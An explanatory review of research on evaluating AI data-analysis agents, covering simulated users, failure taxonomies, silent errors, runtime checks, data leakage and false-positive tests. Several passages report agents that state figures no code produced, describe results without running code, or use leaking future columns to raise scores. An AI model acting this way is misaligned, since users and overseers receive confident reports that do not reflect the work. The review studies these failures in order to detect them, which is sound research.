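*Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) introduced ConDABench, a benchmark of 1,420 questions from 338 published articles and notebooks. A language model extracts questions and answers from these sources. Another model writes code to answer each question, while a reviewer with access to the published answer gives hints until the code reproduces it. The benchmark excludes questions if the code fails to reproduce the answer. Human experts checked 275 of the remaining tasks and found that 93% needed no correction.

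In an example adapted from the benchmark, the agent must find the correlation between budget and rating for low-budget horror films. The question does not define "low-budget", but the hidden code uses a limit of $1 million. The simulated user can see this code but not the answer, and reveals the limit only if the agent asks.

OpenAI's o3 did best, answering 81% of the questions correctly, but it scored 54% on the 103 questions whose code had taken at least three attempts to write. Newer models tended to get more answers right and to have shorter conversations. Dutta and colleagues point out that models may therefore be getting better at solving problems without getting better at long collaborations.

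The low-budget example also shows a weakness in the scoring. An agent might state that it is using a $5 million limit and correctly calculate the correlation for that limit. A real user could then correct the limit, but the benchmark ends the conversation when the agent gives a final answer. If the correlation differs from the published one, the agent gets no credit for stating its assumption.

IDA-Bench gives the simulated user a larger role. Its 25 tasks come from recent Kaggle notebooks that build prediction models. The simulated user, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, receives a script with the goal and six to ten pieces of advice from the notebook, such as treating missing spending as zero. It guides the agent step by step, but gives details only if the agent asks or does something that conflicts with the advice. The agent succeeds if its predictions are at least as good as the original notebook's.

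Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each succeeded on 40% of the tasks. OpenAI's o3 succeeded on only 4%, mostly because it failed to submit valid predictions, and it sometimes described results without running any code. Claude often moved ahead before the user had given all the advice, and averaged about five turns with the user. Gemini kept asking for confirmation, partly following instructions that told agents to get explicit approval before changing the dataset. It averaged 18 turns and sometimes ran out.

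### What a simulated user can stand for

A simulated user can supply a missing fact on request, thousands of times at low cost, which is enough to test whether an agent asks for the fact and then uses it. These tests are most convincing when the simulated user's role is narrow, as in Ambig-DS, where it only has to identify the target or explain the scoring.

A real user may be busy, mistaken or unsure what the words in the request mean. The manager who asks for "low-budget" films may never have thought about a limit, and may choose one only after seeing the range of budgets. The simulated users in Ambig-DS and ConDABench have a settled answer from the start. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that ConDABench leaves out users who change their minds during the conversation. LongDS-Bench includes some scripted changes, but they do not depend on anything the agent has found.

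Giving a simulated user more freedom makes it less predictable. Li and colleagues used another language model to check their simulated user's messages against detailed instructions from the notebooks. This check found that the user sometimes suggested different models, dropped columns that later steps needed, or asked for only part of the work. An agent that followed such a suggestion could make worse predictions without making a mistake itself.

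Li and colleagues also tried a simulated user that passed on more precise instructions a few at a time. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded on 38% of 21 tasks with this user and 24% of the full 25 with the original one. They emphasise that the agent still struggled, and conclude that the weakness lies in the agents rather than the simulated user. The 14-point difference suggests that the user matters too, but the samples are too small to measure the effect well.

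The model that plays the user can also change the scores. In ConDABench, GPT-4o scored 59% as the agent when it also played the user and graded the answers. Its score rose to 63% when Qwen3-32B played the user, and to 69% when Qwen3-32B also graded the answers.

### What single-request scores leave out

GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 on the clear DSBench tasks, but its score fell to 0.32 when the target was ambiguous. An ordinary benchmark would report only the first score. It also wouldn't reward a useful question or a clearly stated assumption, or penalize a string of needless questions.

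Tests of single requests also miss how mistakes build up. If an agent answers 95% of requests correctly and its mistakes are independent, it has an 18% chance of completing 33 turns without an error (0.95³³). In practice, mistakes in a long analysis are often connected. An agent that counts unworn days as zero steps when it first loads the fitness data may use the same table for monthly averages, weekend comparisons and exercise advice. The user would then get several wrong answers that seem to support one another.

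## At which stage do agents go wrong?

An error at any step of an analysis can make the final answer wrong, and the fix depends on where the error occurred. If the fitness-watch agent never planned to deal with days when the watch wasn't worn, it needs better planning instructions. If it planned to remove those days but its code kept them, the code needs better tests.

### Tracing a failure

The harness usually keeps a full record of each run, called a trace or trajectory, with the model's messages, its code and the output of each step. Researchers typically read a sample of failed runs, define the types of mistake they find, and have people or an LLM judge sort the remaining failures into those types.

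*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) classifies agents' failures on the Data Agent Benchmark, which has 104 questions, each with data spread over at least two databases. Two of the researchers read 30 failed runs on questions about books and their reviews, and defined five types of failure.

| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt | The agent doesn't try to solve the task | It refuses without using any of its tools |
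| Wrong plan | The plan would fail even if the agent carried it out perfectly | It averages each book's average rating, when the question requires the average of all ratings |
| Wrong data | The plan is sound, but the agent uses the wrong table or column | It looks for a book's language in columns that don't contain it |
| Wrong implementation | The plan and data are right, but the code is faulty | Code meant to find the publication year (2004) picks up "1932" from the book's ISBN |
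| Runtime error | An outside service fails or takes too long | A request runs for more than ten minutes |

GPT-5 then applied the first four types to 196 other failures, while the team counted runtime errors separately. For each failure, GPT-5 received the question, the correct answer and the trace. It first had to identify the steps that led to the final answer, because an agent may try several approaches and abandon most of them. It then assigned the type that best explained the failure, or more than one if one was not enough, and had to base this on a concrete example from the trace.

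### Why the first error matters most

One mistake can make everything after it wrong. Lei and colleagues give an example from DAComp's data engineering tasks, using a chain of programs. The first program should produce one current row for each customer account, but it produces two for account A001. The second adds advertising costs to each row, so it counts that account's $10,000 twice. The third then reports total spending of $35,000 instead of $25,000, and an average of $17,500 per account instead of $12,500.

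Someone who checks only the last table will find two wrong figures, although the program that calculated them is correct. Removing the duplicate row corrects both figures.

The same thing happened on a larger scale when GPT-5 built such chains from scratch in 2025. The table shows its calculation error rate in each of a chain's three layers, and whether the errors were new or came from an earlier layer.

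| Layer | All errors | Inherited | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (cleaning) | 30% | – | 30% |
| Middle (business rules) | 43% | 36% | 7% |
| Last (summary tables) | 44% | 40% | 4% |

Counting every error makes the last layer look weakest, but counting only new errors makes it look strongest.

Counting only the first error in each analysis makes later stages look more reliable, because fewer analyses reach them without an error. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of failing at each of three stages: planning, execution and interpretation. Out of 100 analyses, 30 will fail at planning, 21 of the remaining 70 at execution, and about 15 of the remaining 49 at interpretation. Planning then accounts for 46% of the failures and interpretation for only 22%, even though the agent is equally reliable at both.

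### Three failures from DAComp

Lei and colleagues also sorted failures in DAComp's open-ended reports into these three stages, and they describe one case of each.

The planning failure came in a task where the agent had to select job listings by the education they required. It filtered the education-requirements column correctly, but it never planned to search the free-text job descriptions or apply the more complex filters that those descriptions needed. Lei and colleagues count these as two missing data sources. The agent therefore analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, and even perfect code in the later steps could not have made up for the missing 23%. It got one point out of four for this part of the rubric.

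In the execution failure, the agent compared sales channels. It calculated sales volume and total revenue correctly, but it reported a simple average of unit prices where the rubric required an average weighted by revenue. Suppose a channel earns $9,000 from a product priced at $10 and $1,000 from one priced at $50. The simple average price is $30, but the revenue-weighted average is $14:

(10 × 9,000 + 50 × 1,000) / 10,000 = 14

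The simple average makes the channel seem to sell mostly expensive goods. The agent still got five out of six points, although the wrong prices led it to misleading conclusions about which channels were profitable.

The interpretation failure came in an analysis of students with suicidal thoughts. The agent selected the right students and calculated every figure correctly, including their average levels of academic and financial pressure. It then had to describe a high-risk profile but only repeated the figures. It also left out a required statement about the limits of the analysis and the sensitivity of the subject.

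Across four models from 2025, an average of 59% of failures occurred in execution, 21% in planning and 20% in interpretation. DAComp's rubrics distribute their points similarly, with 66% for accuracy, 14% for completeness and 20% for insight. Execution failures may therefore be the most common partly because the rubrics check calculations more often than anything else.

### The right data but the wrong computation

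On the Data Agent Benchmark, GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 48%. The table shows how GPT-5 and a second judge, GPT-5.4, classified the failures.

| Type of failure | GPT-5 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong implementation | 57% | 44% |
| Wrong plan | 31% | 42% |
| Wrong data | 11% | 13% |
| No attempt | 1% | 1% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that agents usually find the right data and then go wrong in deciding what to compute or in computing it. Results from both judges support this, but they differ on the share of errors that come from planning and from implementation. In GPT-5.4's results, the two are almost equally common.

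One of the researchers also checked 30 of GPT-5's classifications. The two agreed exactly on 20 runs (67%), partly on three (10%), and not at all on seven (23%). The types ranked in the same order of frequency under both sets of labels. But because the two disagreed this often, the percentages for each type are only rough estimates, and Ma and colleagues say the figures are meant for comparing the types.

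The line between planning and implementation is hard to draw. Ma and colleagues treat averaging the books' averages as a planning error, but in their instructions to the judge, an example of wrong implementation is nearly the same mistake, dividing by the number of entities instead of the number of records. Lei and colleagues classify their example, a simple average of prices, as an execution error. The agent used the wrong kind of average in each case, and whether that counts as a bad plan or bad code depends on how much detail the grader expects a plan to contain.

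Many of the clearer implementation errors occurred when agents extracted facts from text. The agents nearly always did this with regular expressions, patterns that match particular sequences of characters. A pattern for "MALE" also matches the end of "FEMALE", so one agent recorded the wrong sex for some patients. In a set of patent records, dates appear in forms such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019". No agent wrote a pattern that matched all these forms, and none answered any patent question correctly in the main test.

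The agents received a description of every table and hints about known problems in the data. When Ma and colleagues removed both, accuracy fell by only two to five points, so this help may explain little of why the agents found the right data so often. The hints sometimes did harm. On one question, an agent had the right answer, then read a hint about damaged identifiers that applied to other questions, and replaced its answer with a wrong one.

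### One stage or the whole pipeline

A trace can suggest where an analysis failed. Researchers can test this by replacing the suspect stage's output with a correct version and rerunning the later stages. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used this method and also compared agents' work on single stages with their work on the whole analysis.

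The data come from experiments in which scientists use light to activate particular nerve cells in fruit flies and film their behavior. The analysis has seven stages. The early stages track each fly through the video and locate 21 points on its body, later ones identify walking and individual steps, and the last tests whether activating the cells changed how long the flies' feet stayed on the ground.

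The agents attempted each stage separately, with correct inputs, and then the whole pipeline with the same instructions for every stage. The table shows average scores from three runs. The researchers based the pass mark, a score of 1, on the scientists' own solutions.

| Stage | Claude Opus 4.6, stage alone | Claude Opus 4.6, whole pipeline | GPT-5.4, stage alone | GPT-5.4, whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
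| Locating body points | 1.38 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 0.25 |
| Identifying walking | 2.28 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 1.12 |
| Final statistical test | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.30 |

(Claude worked in the Claude Code harness and GPT-5.4 in Codex.)

Inherited errors cannot explain the lower scores for the first two stages in the table, because the researchers tested those programs on separate data. The agents had built simpler solutions. Claude trained its models that locate body points for fewer rounds. GPT-5.4 left out data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images), which it had used in every single-stage run. Both agents' programs for identifying walking lacked measurements over short stretches of time, which every single-stage version had included. Nearly half of the models the agents submitted for these two stages broke the formatting instructions, so the researchers could not test them.

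Errors inherited from earlier stages did lower the agents' scores on the final stage. When the agents were given only correct tracking of the flies, neither passed in any run. Giving them correct results from all the earlier stages raised Claude's score from 0.47 to 0.93 and GPT-5.4's from 0.30 to 0.83. The errors therefore came from several stages, and Claude's statistical work was probably also slightly worse than when it did that stage alone.

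Stage scores therefore cannot be added or multiplied to predict how an agent will do on a whole analysis. Even if failures at different stages were unrelated, multiplying the scores would assume that the agent works as carefully on each stage of a long task as on a short one, and these agents did not. Horstmann and colleagues suspect that the agents had trouble keeping track of long instructions and a long task. The study used one pipeline and three runs per agent, which is too few to show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

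Agents also did worse when they had no score to aim for. When locating body points, they could check their work against labelled examples, and they submitted their best version in nine of the 11 runs that had more than one. When tracking the flies, they had to judge the quality themselves. In six of eight such runs they submitted a version worse than an earlier one, and in four it was worse than their first. They often looked at images of their results but missed errors that a person would have noticed, such as markers that were not on the flies.

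### When a good plan leads to bad code

A study of eye-disease data shows how much an agent's plan and its execution can differ. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the records of 7,802 eyes treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and compared its work with a published analysis of the same data. In nine runs, the agent only proposed research questions. In another nine, it received the aims of the study, wrote its own plan and carried it out. In the last nine, it carried out a plan the researchers had written.

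All nine of the agent's own plans named the right methods, the Kaplan–Meier estimate and the Cox model. The Kaplan–Meier estimate shows what share of eyes have reached an outcome by a given time, and the Cox model relates the rate of reaching that outcome to factors such as age and starting vision.

The Kaplan–Meier results were also close to correct. In all 17 completed runs, the agent estimated that half the eyes would reach good vision within 2.03 or 2.04 years. But in seven of the nine runs based on its own plans, the code used a strict inequality that wrongly left out eyes exactly on a boundary, so the analysis included 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. The error hardly changed the estimate, so a reader who checked only that figure would have missed it.

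The Cox models were less reliable, and the two best plans produced the worst code. One plan correctly treated starting vision as a continuous measurement, but the code divided it into categories and crashed. The other plan left the number of injections out of the model, but the code included it. Including it lowered the estimated effect of starting with five more letters on an eye chart from 1.434 to 1.329. A value of 1.434 means that eyes reached good vision at a 43% higher rate. The least specific plan led to the correct group of eyes.

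Given the researchers' plan, the agent selected the correct group of eyes in seven of the eight runs that finished. But it still tended to include the number of injections in its formula, even though the plan excluded it and explained why. In four of the eight runs, the estimated effect of starting vision was between 1.22 and 1.26. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend checking the formula in the code, because it can be wrong even when the plan is correct.

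In the original runs, the agent never tested whether the data met the assumptions of the Cox model. Some of the data violated them, which the published analysis had also missed. When the researchers later told the agent to run diagnostic checks, it did so in 17 of 18 runs.

Of the 17 written summaries, eight were fully satisfactory, seven had minor problems and two had serious ones. In one of the worst, the agent wrote that patients with better starting vision kept good vision for a shorter time, and called this paradoxical. This apparent failure of interpretation began with a coding error that reversed the result. A careful analyst would have treated the strange finding as a reason to check the code.

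### Diagnosis by skill and by screen control

*AgenticDataBench* divides the work more finely than stages do. Experts labelled its 344 tasks with 433 skills, such as handling missing data, with an average of about 23 skills per task. An LLM compares the agent's solution with the reference and scores each skill. Agents were weakest at aligning and merging data, making histograms and cleaning text. Skill scores are more useful to a developer than a total score, but the LLM is also told how well the agent did on the task and gives skill scores in line with that result. Agreement between skill scores and task results is therefore weak evidence that the diagnosis is right. A low skill score may also reflect the harness. One harness stopped any step after a minute, which cut off the training of larger models and lowered its agents' scores for model training.

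Agents in *DSAgentBench* work through an ordinary desktop, using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, so they can fail before any analysis begins. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) inspected 604 runs by commercial models and found that poor screen control, such as clicking in the wrong place, caused 80% of GPT-4o's failures. It caused 33% of failures for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best agent, while faulty code was the largest cause at 44%. GPT-4o failed about three-quarters of the tasks, often before its code could matter, while Claude failed 43% and got far enough to make other mistakes, so the 44% figure doesn't mean that Claude writes worse code.

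### Why the studies point to different stages

Lei and colleagues found that execution was the weakest stage, and so did Ma and colleagues with their first judge. But in BLADE, the stronger models of 2024 had more trouble choosing variables and statistical models than writing code. Horstmann and colleagues found large differences between stages that all involve writing code. Task design explains much, but not all, of the variation in these findings.

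Ma and colleagues deliberately made data hard to extract and match in the Data Agent Benchmark. They hid values in sentences, wrote the same amount in different ways ("1.5M" or "one million five hundred thousand dollars"), and changed identifiers so that they no longer matched. Of the 104 questions, 84% require the agent to extract values from text. BLADE's agents had a single dataset and an open research question, so they had to extract less and make more decisions. The Data Agent Benchmark also has no category for interpretation, because the answers to its questions are names and figures.

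The eye-disease study gives more direct evidence, because the model and data stayed the same while the task changed. With a detailed plan, the agent mostly stopped selecting the wrong eyes, and its main remaining problem was the formula. So the weakest stage depended partly on how much of the work the researchers had already done.

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of an error. BLADE's figures for working code measure whether the code ran. The code with the strict inequality and the code that took "1932" from an ISBN would both pass, but Ma and colleagues would count both as implementation errors. An agent can therefore be very good at writing code that runs and still often get a wrong result, such as the wrong publication year.

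## How can an analysis run without error and still be wrong?

Code that takes the year "1932" from a book's ISBN doesn't crash, so nothing warns the agent or the user that the year is wrong. Yan and colleagues, who built the RADAR harness, call this a silent error, meaning a plausible but wrong result with no sign that anything failed. An agent can produce one by combining tables incorrectly, reporting figures it never computed, training a model on information the model shouldn't have, or mistaking noise for a pattern.

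### Twenty-five rows from two lists of five

In one task described by Yan and colleagues, an agent had to place two top-five rankings side by side. Suppose one ranking lists a shop's best-selling products and the other its most-returned products. The agent could write this database query:

```sql
SELECT * FROM top_sales, top_returns;
```

The query doesn't say which rows belong together, so the database pairs every row of one table with every row of the other. The result has 5 × 5 = 25 rows, and it begins like this:

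| Place | Best seller | Sales | Place | Most returned | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kettle | 900 | 1 | Lamp | 60 |
| 1 | Kettle | 900 | 2 | Toaster | 45 |
| 1 | Kettle | 900 | 3 | Fan | 40 |

The table has no empty cells and every figure in it is correct, but only five of the 25 rows pair products with the same place. Adding up the sales column counts each product five times. The correlation between sales and returns is exactly zero whatever the data, because every sales figure appears with every returns figure. The average of the sales column is still right, so an agent that checked only the average would miss the error.

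The correct query matches the places:

```sql
SELECT * FROM top_sales
JOIN top_returns ON top_sales.place = top_returns.place;
```

A join can also drop rows. In another example from the same study, an agent joined two tables by year and kept only the years that appeared in both. This dropped one year, and the agent didn't detect the loss.

### Counting silent errors

Yan and colleagues audited failed runs by DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its own plans and results, to find out how common such errors are. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 of the 1,054 tasks in KramaBench, DA-Code and DABStep. In 405 of those 580 runs (70%), it returned a normal-looking but wrong result without reporting a failure. Only 84 tasks ended without a result.

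They sorted the silent errors into five categories. The examples here are made up.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong scope or selection | Using the whole of 2025 when the question is about the summer |
| Wrong transformation | Joining tables in a way that duplicates rows |
| Wrong calculation | Taking a simple average where the question needs a weighted one |
| Wrong output | Returning 0.25 when the task asks for a percentage |
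| Fabricated or unsupported data | Making up values for a file that didn't load |

The count of 405 silent errors is probably too low, because the audit covered only runs that scored zero. In KramaBench, an agent that answers 2.2 when the reference answer is 2.0 can score 0.91. That answer may also be a silent error, but the audit would have excluded it.

### What a runtime check can detect

The agent must declare which tables each operation uses, and RADAR compares the operation with the information it already has about those tables' columns, row counts and values.

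RADAR rejects a query that combines two tables with several rows each but gives no rule for matching the rows. The agent must then either supply a rule or explicitly request every combination. In the ranking task, the agent responded by matching the entries by rank. RADAR also rejects a query that names a column found in none of its tables.

For a filter value, such as "United States" in the earlier example, RADAR needs a complete list of the column's values before it can reject the query. The exact condition is:

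0 < d ≤ τ  and  |L| = |set(L)| = d

Here d is the number of distinct non-empty values in the column, L is the list RADAR stores, and τ is the maximum length of a list it will collect. The condition means L contains each of these values exactly once.

Some results look suspicious but could be right. A query for customers who complained twice in one day might correctly return no rows. In such cases, RADAR returns the empty table with information about the filter values and join columns, and the agent decides whether to change the query.

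When both systems used DeepSeek V4-Flash, RADAR made 289 silent errors on the 1,054 tasks, 29% fewer than DS-STAR. RADAR failed to deliver a result on only 24 tasks, so the improvement didn't come from leaving more tasks unanswered.

RADAR and DS-STAR are different agents, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checks. With its checks, feedback and automatic repairs switched off, RADAR made 377 silent errors. With them on, it made 88 fewer, a 23% reduction. Without its initial exploration of the files, it made 409 silent errors, slightly more than DS-STAR.

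The checks work best on mistakes that are visible in the data. Among tasks where the agent delivered a result, wrong transformations fell from 12.4% with DS-STAR to 3.7% with RADAR, while errors of scope or selection fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. Software can check whether a column contains "United States", but it can't easily detect that the user meant only the summer. None of these checks would stop the fitness-watch agent from averaging in the days when the user didn't wear the watch, since the steps column exists, zero is a valid number and the result isn't empty.

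### Figures that no code produced

An agent's report can also contain figures that no code produced. Based on a reading of failed runs, *DSAEval* describes agents that confidently reported accuracy values, model settings and other results that didn't exist. It doesn't report how often this happened.

An invented figure can hide an earlier failure. Suppose an agent tries to train a model to recognise photographs of shoes, but the training crashes and the agent runs out of steps. Its report still gives an accuracy of 91.4%. The figure is believable, so someone who reads only the report has no reason to doubt it.

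A checker can find the problem in the execution record. No output contains 91.4%, and the only training run ended in an error. If the figure did appear, the checker would still have to confirm that it came from the final version of the model and from the right data. An agent could quote a real accuracy figure from an attempt it had abandoned.

The LLM judge in *DSAEval* makes this comparison, but it can make mistakes. In one published example, an agent based on MiMo-V2-Flash forecast the output of a wind turbine and reported an average error of 77.28%. The judge wrote that the code had not produced this figure, then wrote that the code had calculated it. Its objection seems to have been that the figure differed from the reference answer of 2.62%, but that difference doesn't show that the agent invented the figure.

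The reference was doubtful anyway. The agent was supposed to train on the first 5,000 observations and test on the "next" 15, but the question puts those 15 at positions 1,000 to 1,014, which are inside the training data. A simple program that searched the execution record for the reported figure would have avoided the judge's mistake, although it would need to allow for rounding.

Comparing the report with the record also reveals little about what the report leaves out. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested language models as auditors of research claims, using 50 claims from each of three research agents. In one example, an agent had used the same validation data to choose a model and to evaluate it, and its report had dropped a warning about this. All three auditors missed the omission. Such a report could make the model look better than it is even if every figure matched the record.

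### How leakage raises measured accuracy

The missing warning was about a form of data leakage. To estimate how well a model will predict new cases, an analyst normally sets some rows aside as a test set and trains the model on the rest. If information from the test rows affects the training, the test becomes too easy.

Suppose a company wants to predict which customers will cancel. Half of them do, and postcode has nothing to do with it. Each postcode has two customers, one in the training set and one in the test set. The agent replaces each postcode with the share of its customers who cancelled, a technique called target encoding:

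```python
df["postcode_rate"] = df.groupby("postcode")["cancelled"].transform("mean")
train, test = train_test_split(df)
```

The code runs, but it calculates the rate before splitting the data. Each test customer's own outcome is therefore part of the number that the model uses to predict it. There are four equally likely cases:

| Test customer | Other customer | Rate for postcode | Prediction |
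|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | Cancelled | 100% | Will cancel (right) |
| Cancelled | Stayed | 50% | A guess |
| Stayed | Cancelled | 50% | A guess |
| Stayed | Stayed | 0% | Will stay (right) |

The model is always right in two of the four cases and right half the time in the other two, so its measured accuracy is 75%. For new customers, whose outcomes nobody knows yet, its accuracy will be 50%, no better than chance. The agent should have split the data first and calculated the rates from the training rows alone.

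In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) measured the effect of five such mistakes on eight datasets, two of them synthetic. Each of the 600 comparisons paired a correct analysis with one that contained a mistake, using the same type of model and the same data split. The measure was ROC-AUC, as in the cactus task, scaled here so that random guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100.

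| Mistake | Average change in ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Target encoding before the split | +2.42 points |
| Choosing the best columns before the split | +1.93 points |
| Copying a fifth of the test rows into the training data | +1.52 points |
| Rescaling columns before the split | −0.01 points |
| Filling missing values before the split | −0.11 points |

The last two effects are too small to distinguish from zero. Those two mistakes use the test rows but not their outcomes, so they help the model much less. Sharma warns that these mistakes could matter more with other data or methods.

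The gain from target encoding is far smaller than the 25 points in the postcode example, partly because the models also had useful columns and some were already close to perfect. The gain is also smaller when each category has more rows, because each test outcome has less influence on the category's average. For one type of model, the average gain was 5.87 points with about two rows per category and 0.61 points with 50.

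People make these mistakes as well. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) cites a review by Kapoor and Narayanan that lists 294 papers with documented leakage in 17 fields. An agent can repeat the mistake in many more analyses, often with nobody reading the code. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) tested two open-source systems that carry out research and reported that they used test data during training.

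### Columns from the future

Correctly split data can still leak, because some columns contain information that won't exist yet when the prediction is needed. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents use such columns when they predict which hospital patients will die.

A prediction of whether a patient will die is useful when the patient is admitted. But hospital records also include the length of the stay, the procedures performed and any complications that developed later. These columns help predict deaths in old records, even though nobody knows their values at admission.

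In the main experiment, the agents explored synthetic hospital records with Python and then chose the columns and the model. The table shows how many runs used at least one column recorded after admission.

| Instructions | DeepSeek V3, August | GPT-4o, August | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, September | GPT-6 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the highest ROC-AUC | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
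| Predict at admission and use nothing later | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The same, with a warning of an audit | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| Revise after feedback from a checking program | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | – | – |

The newer models followed the rule once someone stated it. Their failures without it were partly due to the request, which didn't say when the prediction would be made. A careful analyst would ask, or at least state an assumption, as in the tests of ambiguous requests by Stoisser and colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the later columns with and without the rule, but this was a small test in a chat window.

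With only ten runs per condition, an agent that leaks in none of them could plausibly still have a true leak rate as high as 31%. The August results are also weaker evidence because the researchers no longer have the full records of those runs.

Leaking columns are tempting because they raise the score. Bao and colleagues also tested a simple program, with no language model, that adds one column at a time and keeps each one that raises the score. It chose every leaking column in all ten trials.

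Leakage is easier to see in some scores than in others. In real records of 430,731 admissions to one hospital, the leaking columns raised ROC-AUC by only 0.07 but raised AUPRC by 0.38, both on a scale from 0 to 1. AUPRC reflects precision, the share of flagged patients who die, as the number of flagged patients varies.

The two measures can differ this much when deaths are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients die. One model flags 400 patients, 100 of whom die, and a leaking model finds the same 100 deaths by flagging only 200. Precision doubles, from 25% to 50%. But the share of survivors wrongly flagged, which ROC-AUC depends on, falls only from about 3% to 1%. Switching to AUPRC makes the leak easier to see but doesn't remove the incentive to use it. The simple program chose the same columns when it optimized AUPRC.

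To detect the leaks, Bao and colleagues labelled each column according to when its value becomes known:

Aⱼ = 1 if tⱼ ≤ t_pred, and 0 otherwise

Here tⱼ is the time when column j becomes available and t_pred is the time of the prediction. The checking program rejects any column labelled 0. If an agent combines several columns into a "risk score", the score gets the lowest of their labels, so one late column is enough to get it rejected. The program also rejects a combined column if the agent doesn't say what went into it.

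The checking program catches leaks more reliably than a filter that looks for suspicious column names. When the researchers renamed the leaking columns, for example by changing "length of stay" to "severity_index", the filter went from catching the leak in all ten trials to catching it in none, while the program still caught it every time. However, the program relies on the agent to describe combined columns accurately, and independent clinical experts haven't yet checked the labels for the real hospital data.

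According to *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a model that still beats chance when the outcomes are random is another warning sign that the analyst used test outcomes to choose columns. The postcode example shows the same thing, with 75% accuracy on outcomes that postcode can't predict. But shuffling the outcomes won't reveal the problem with length of stay, because it breaks the connection between a long stay and death. The model's accuracy then falls to chance, as it would in a sound analysis.

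### Finding a pattern in shuffled data

Even without leakage, an agent can report a relationship that isn't there. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests for such false positives. The researchers tried the tests in April 2026 on GPT-5.2-Codex, using 11 datasets from BLADE, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

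For each dataset, the agent ran 100 analyses, 20 with each of five changes that shouldn't affect the answer:

- extra columns that have nothing to do with the question;
- anonymous column names, such as "feature1";
- the original column names in the wrong order, with correct descriptions;
- a statement in the request that the answer is probably yes; and
- a statement that the answer is probably no.

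It then ran another 100 analyses with the same changes, but on data in which the researchers had shuffled every column separately. Shuffling keeps the values in each column but destroys the relationships between columns, so an agent should find no evidence for a "yes" answer.

The "Yes check" tests whether the average answer on the real data is reliably above 50. The researchers repeatedly draw random samples from the 100 answers and calculate each sample's average. The dataset passes if fewer than 5% of those averages are 50 or below.

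The "Overlap check" compares the answers on the real data with those on the shuffled data:

OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_shuffled(x)) dx

Here f_real and f_shuffled are smooth curves that show how often the agent gave each answer x. An overlap of 0 means the two sets of answers are completely separate, and 1 means they are identical. The researchers set the limit for passing at 0.2.

A simplified example with three groups of answers shows the calculation:

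| Answer | Real data | Shuffled data | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 41 to 60 | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| 61 to 100 | 60% | 5% | 5% |

The smaller shares add up to 30%, so the overlap is 0.30 and the dataset fails. The agent usually answers yes on the real data, but its answers are too similar to those it gives when there is nothing to find.

Five of the 11 datasets passed both checks. Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a yes was poorly supported for the other six. For five of those six, the agent's average answer was on the "no" side. Only the sixth, about schools and their student–teacher ratios, had an average on the "yes" side (55.8), and it failed because its answers overlapped too much with those from the shuffled data (0.28). A question about mortgages had a slightly lower average (53.5) but passed because its overlap was only 0.10.

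More worryingly, the agent answered yes at least once for every dataset, including the five where it usually answered no. A user who runs the agent once could therefore get a confident report that most repeat runs would contradict.

The agent also sometimes gave a strong yes on shuffled data. In some cases it misunderstood statistical significance. In others it ran several tests and based its answer on the one with the lowest p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real relationship. If an analyst runs five independent tests on noise and accepts any p-value below 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Tests on the same data are usually related, so the chance would often be lower, but still above 5%.

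Asking for a confidence estimate didn't help much. The researchers showed each analysis to a second agent and asked it how many of 100 reasonable repetitions would give a more positive answer. Its estimates correlated with the actual results at 0.34 on real data and only 0.18 on shuffled data.

The checks require 200 runs per question, although most classifications settled after about five runs on the real data. The checks can also miss important errors. Towns that sell more ice cream may have more drownings because both rise in hot weather. An agent that consistently concluded that ice cream causes drowning would pass both checks, since the correlation exists in the real data and disappears when the columns are shuffled.

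Passing doesn't show that an effect is large enough to matter, either. The researchers made new versions of the data in which the explanatory columns accounted for only 1% of the variation in the outcome. The agent's average answer was still yes for the mortgage question and the question about football referees and red cards. Someone deciding whether to hire more teachers would also want to know how large the benefit is.

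### What an end-to-end score catches, misses and rewards

An end-to-end score catches a silent error if the error changes the final answer and the benchmark has a strict answer key. An agent that adds up sales over all 25 rows will get the wrong total and score zero. But an agent that stops and reports that it can't match the rankings will usually score zero too, even though it does the user much less harm.

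Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 |
| Says it can't answer | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 10 |
| Ordinary score | 60 | 60 |
| Score with one point off for each wrong answer | 20 | 50 |

The agents get the same ordinary score, but a user of Agent A gets four times as many wrong answers that look right. The right penalty for such answers depends on the work, because a wrong drug dose does far more harm than a wrong guess about which product sold best.

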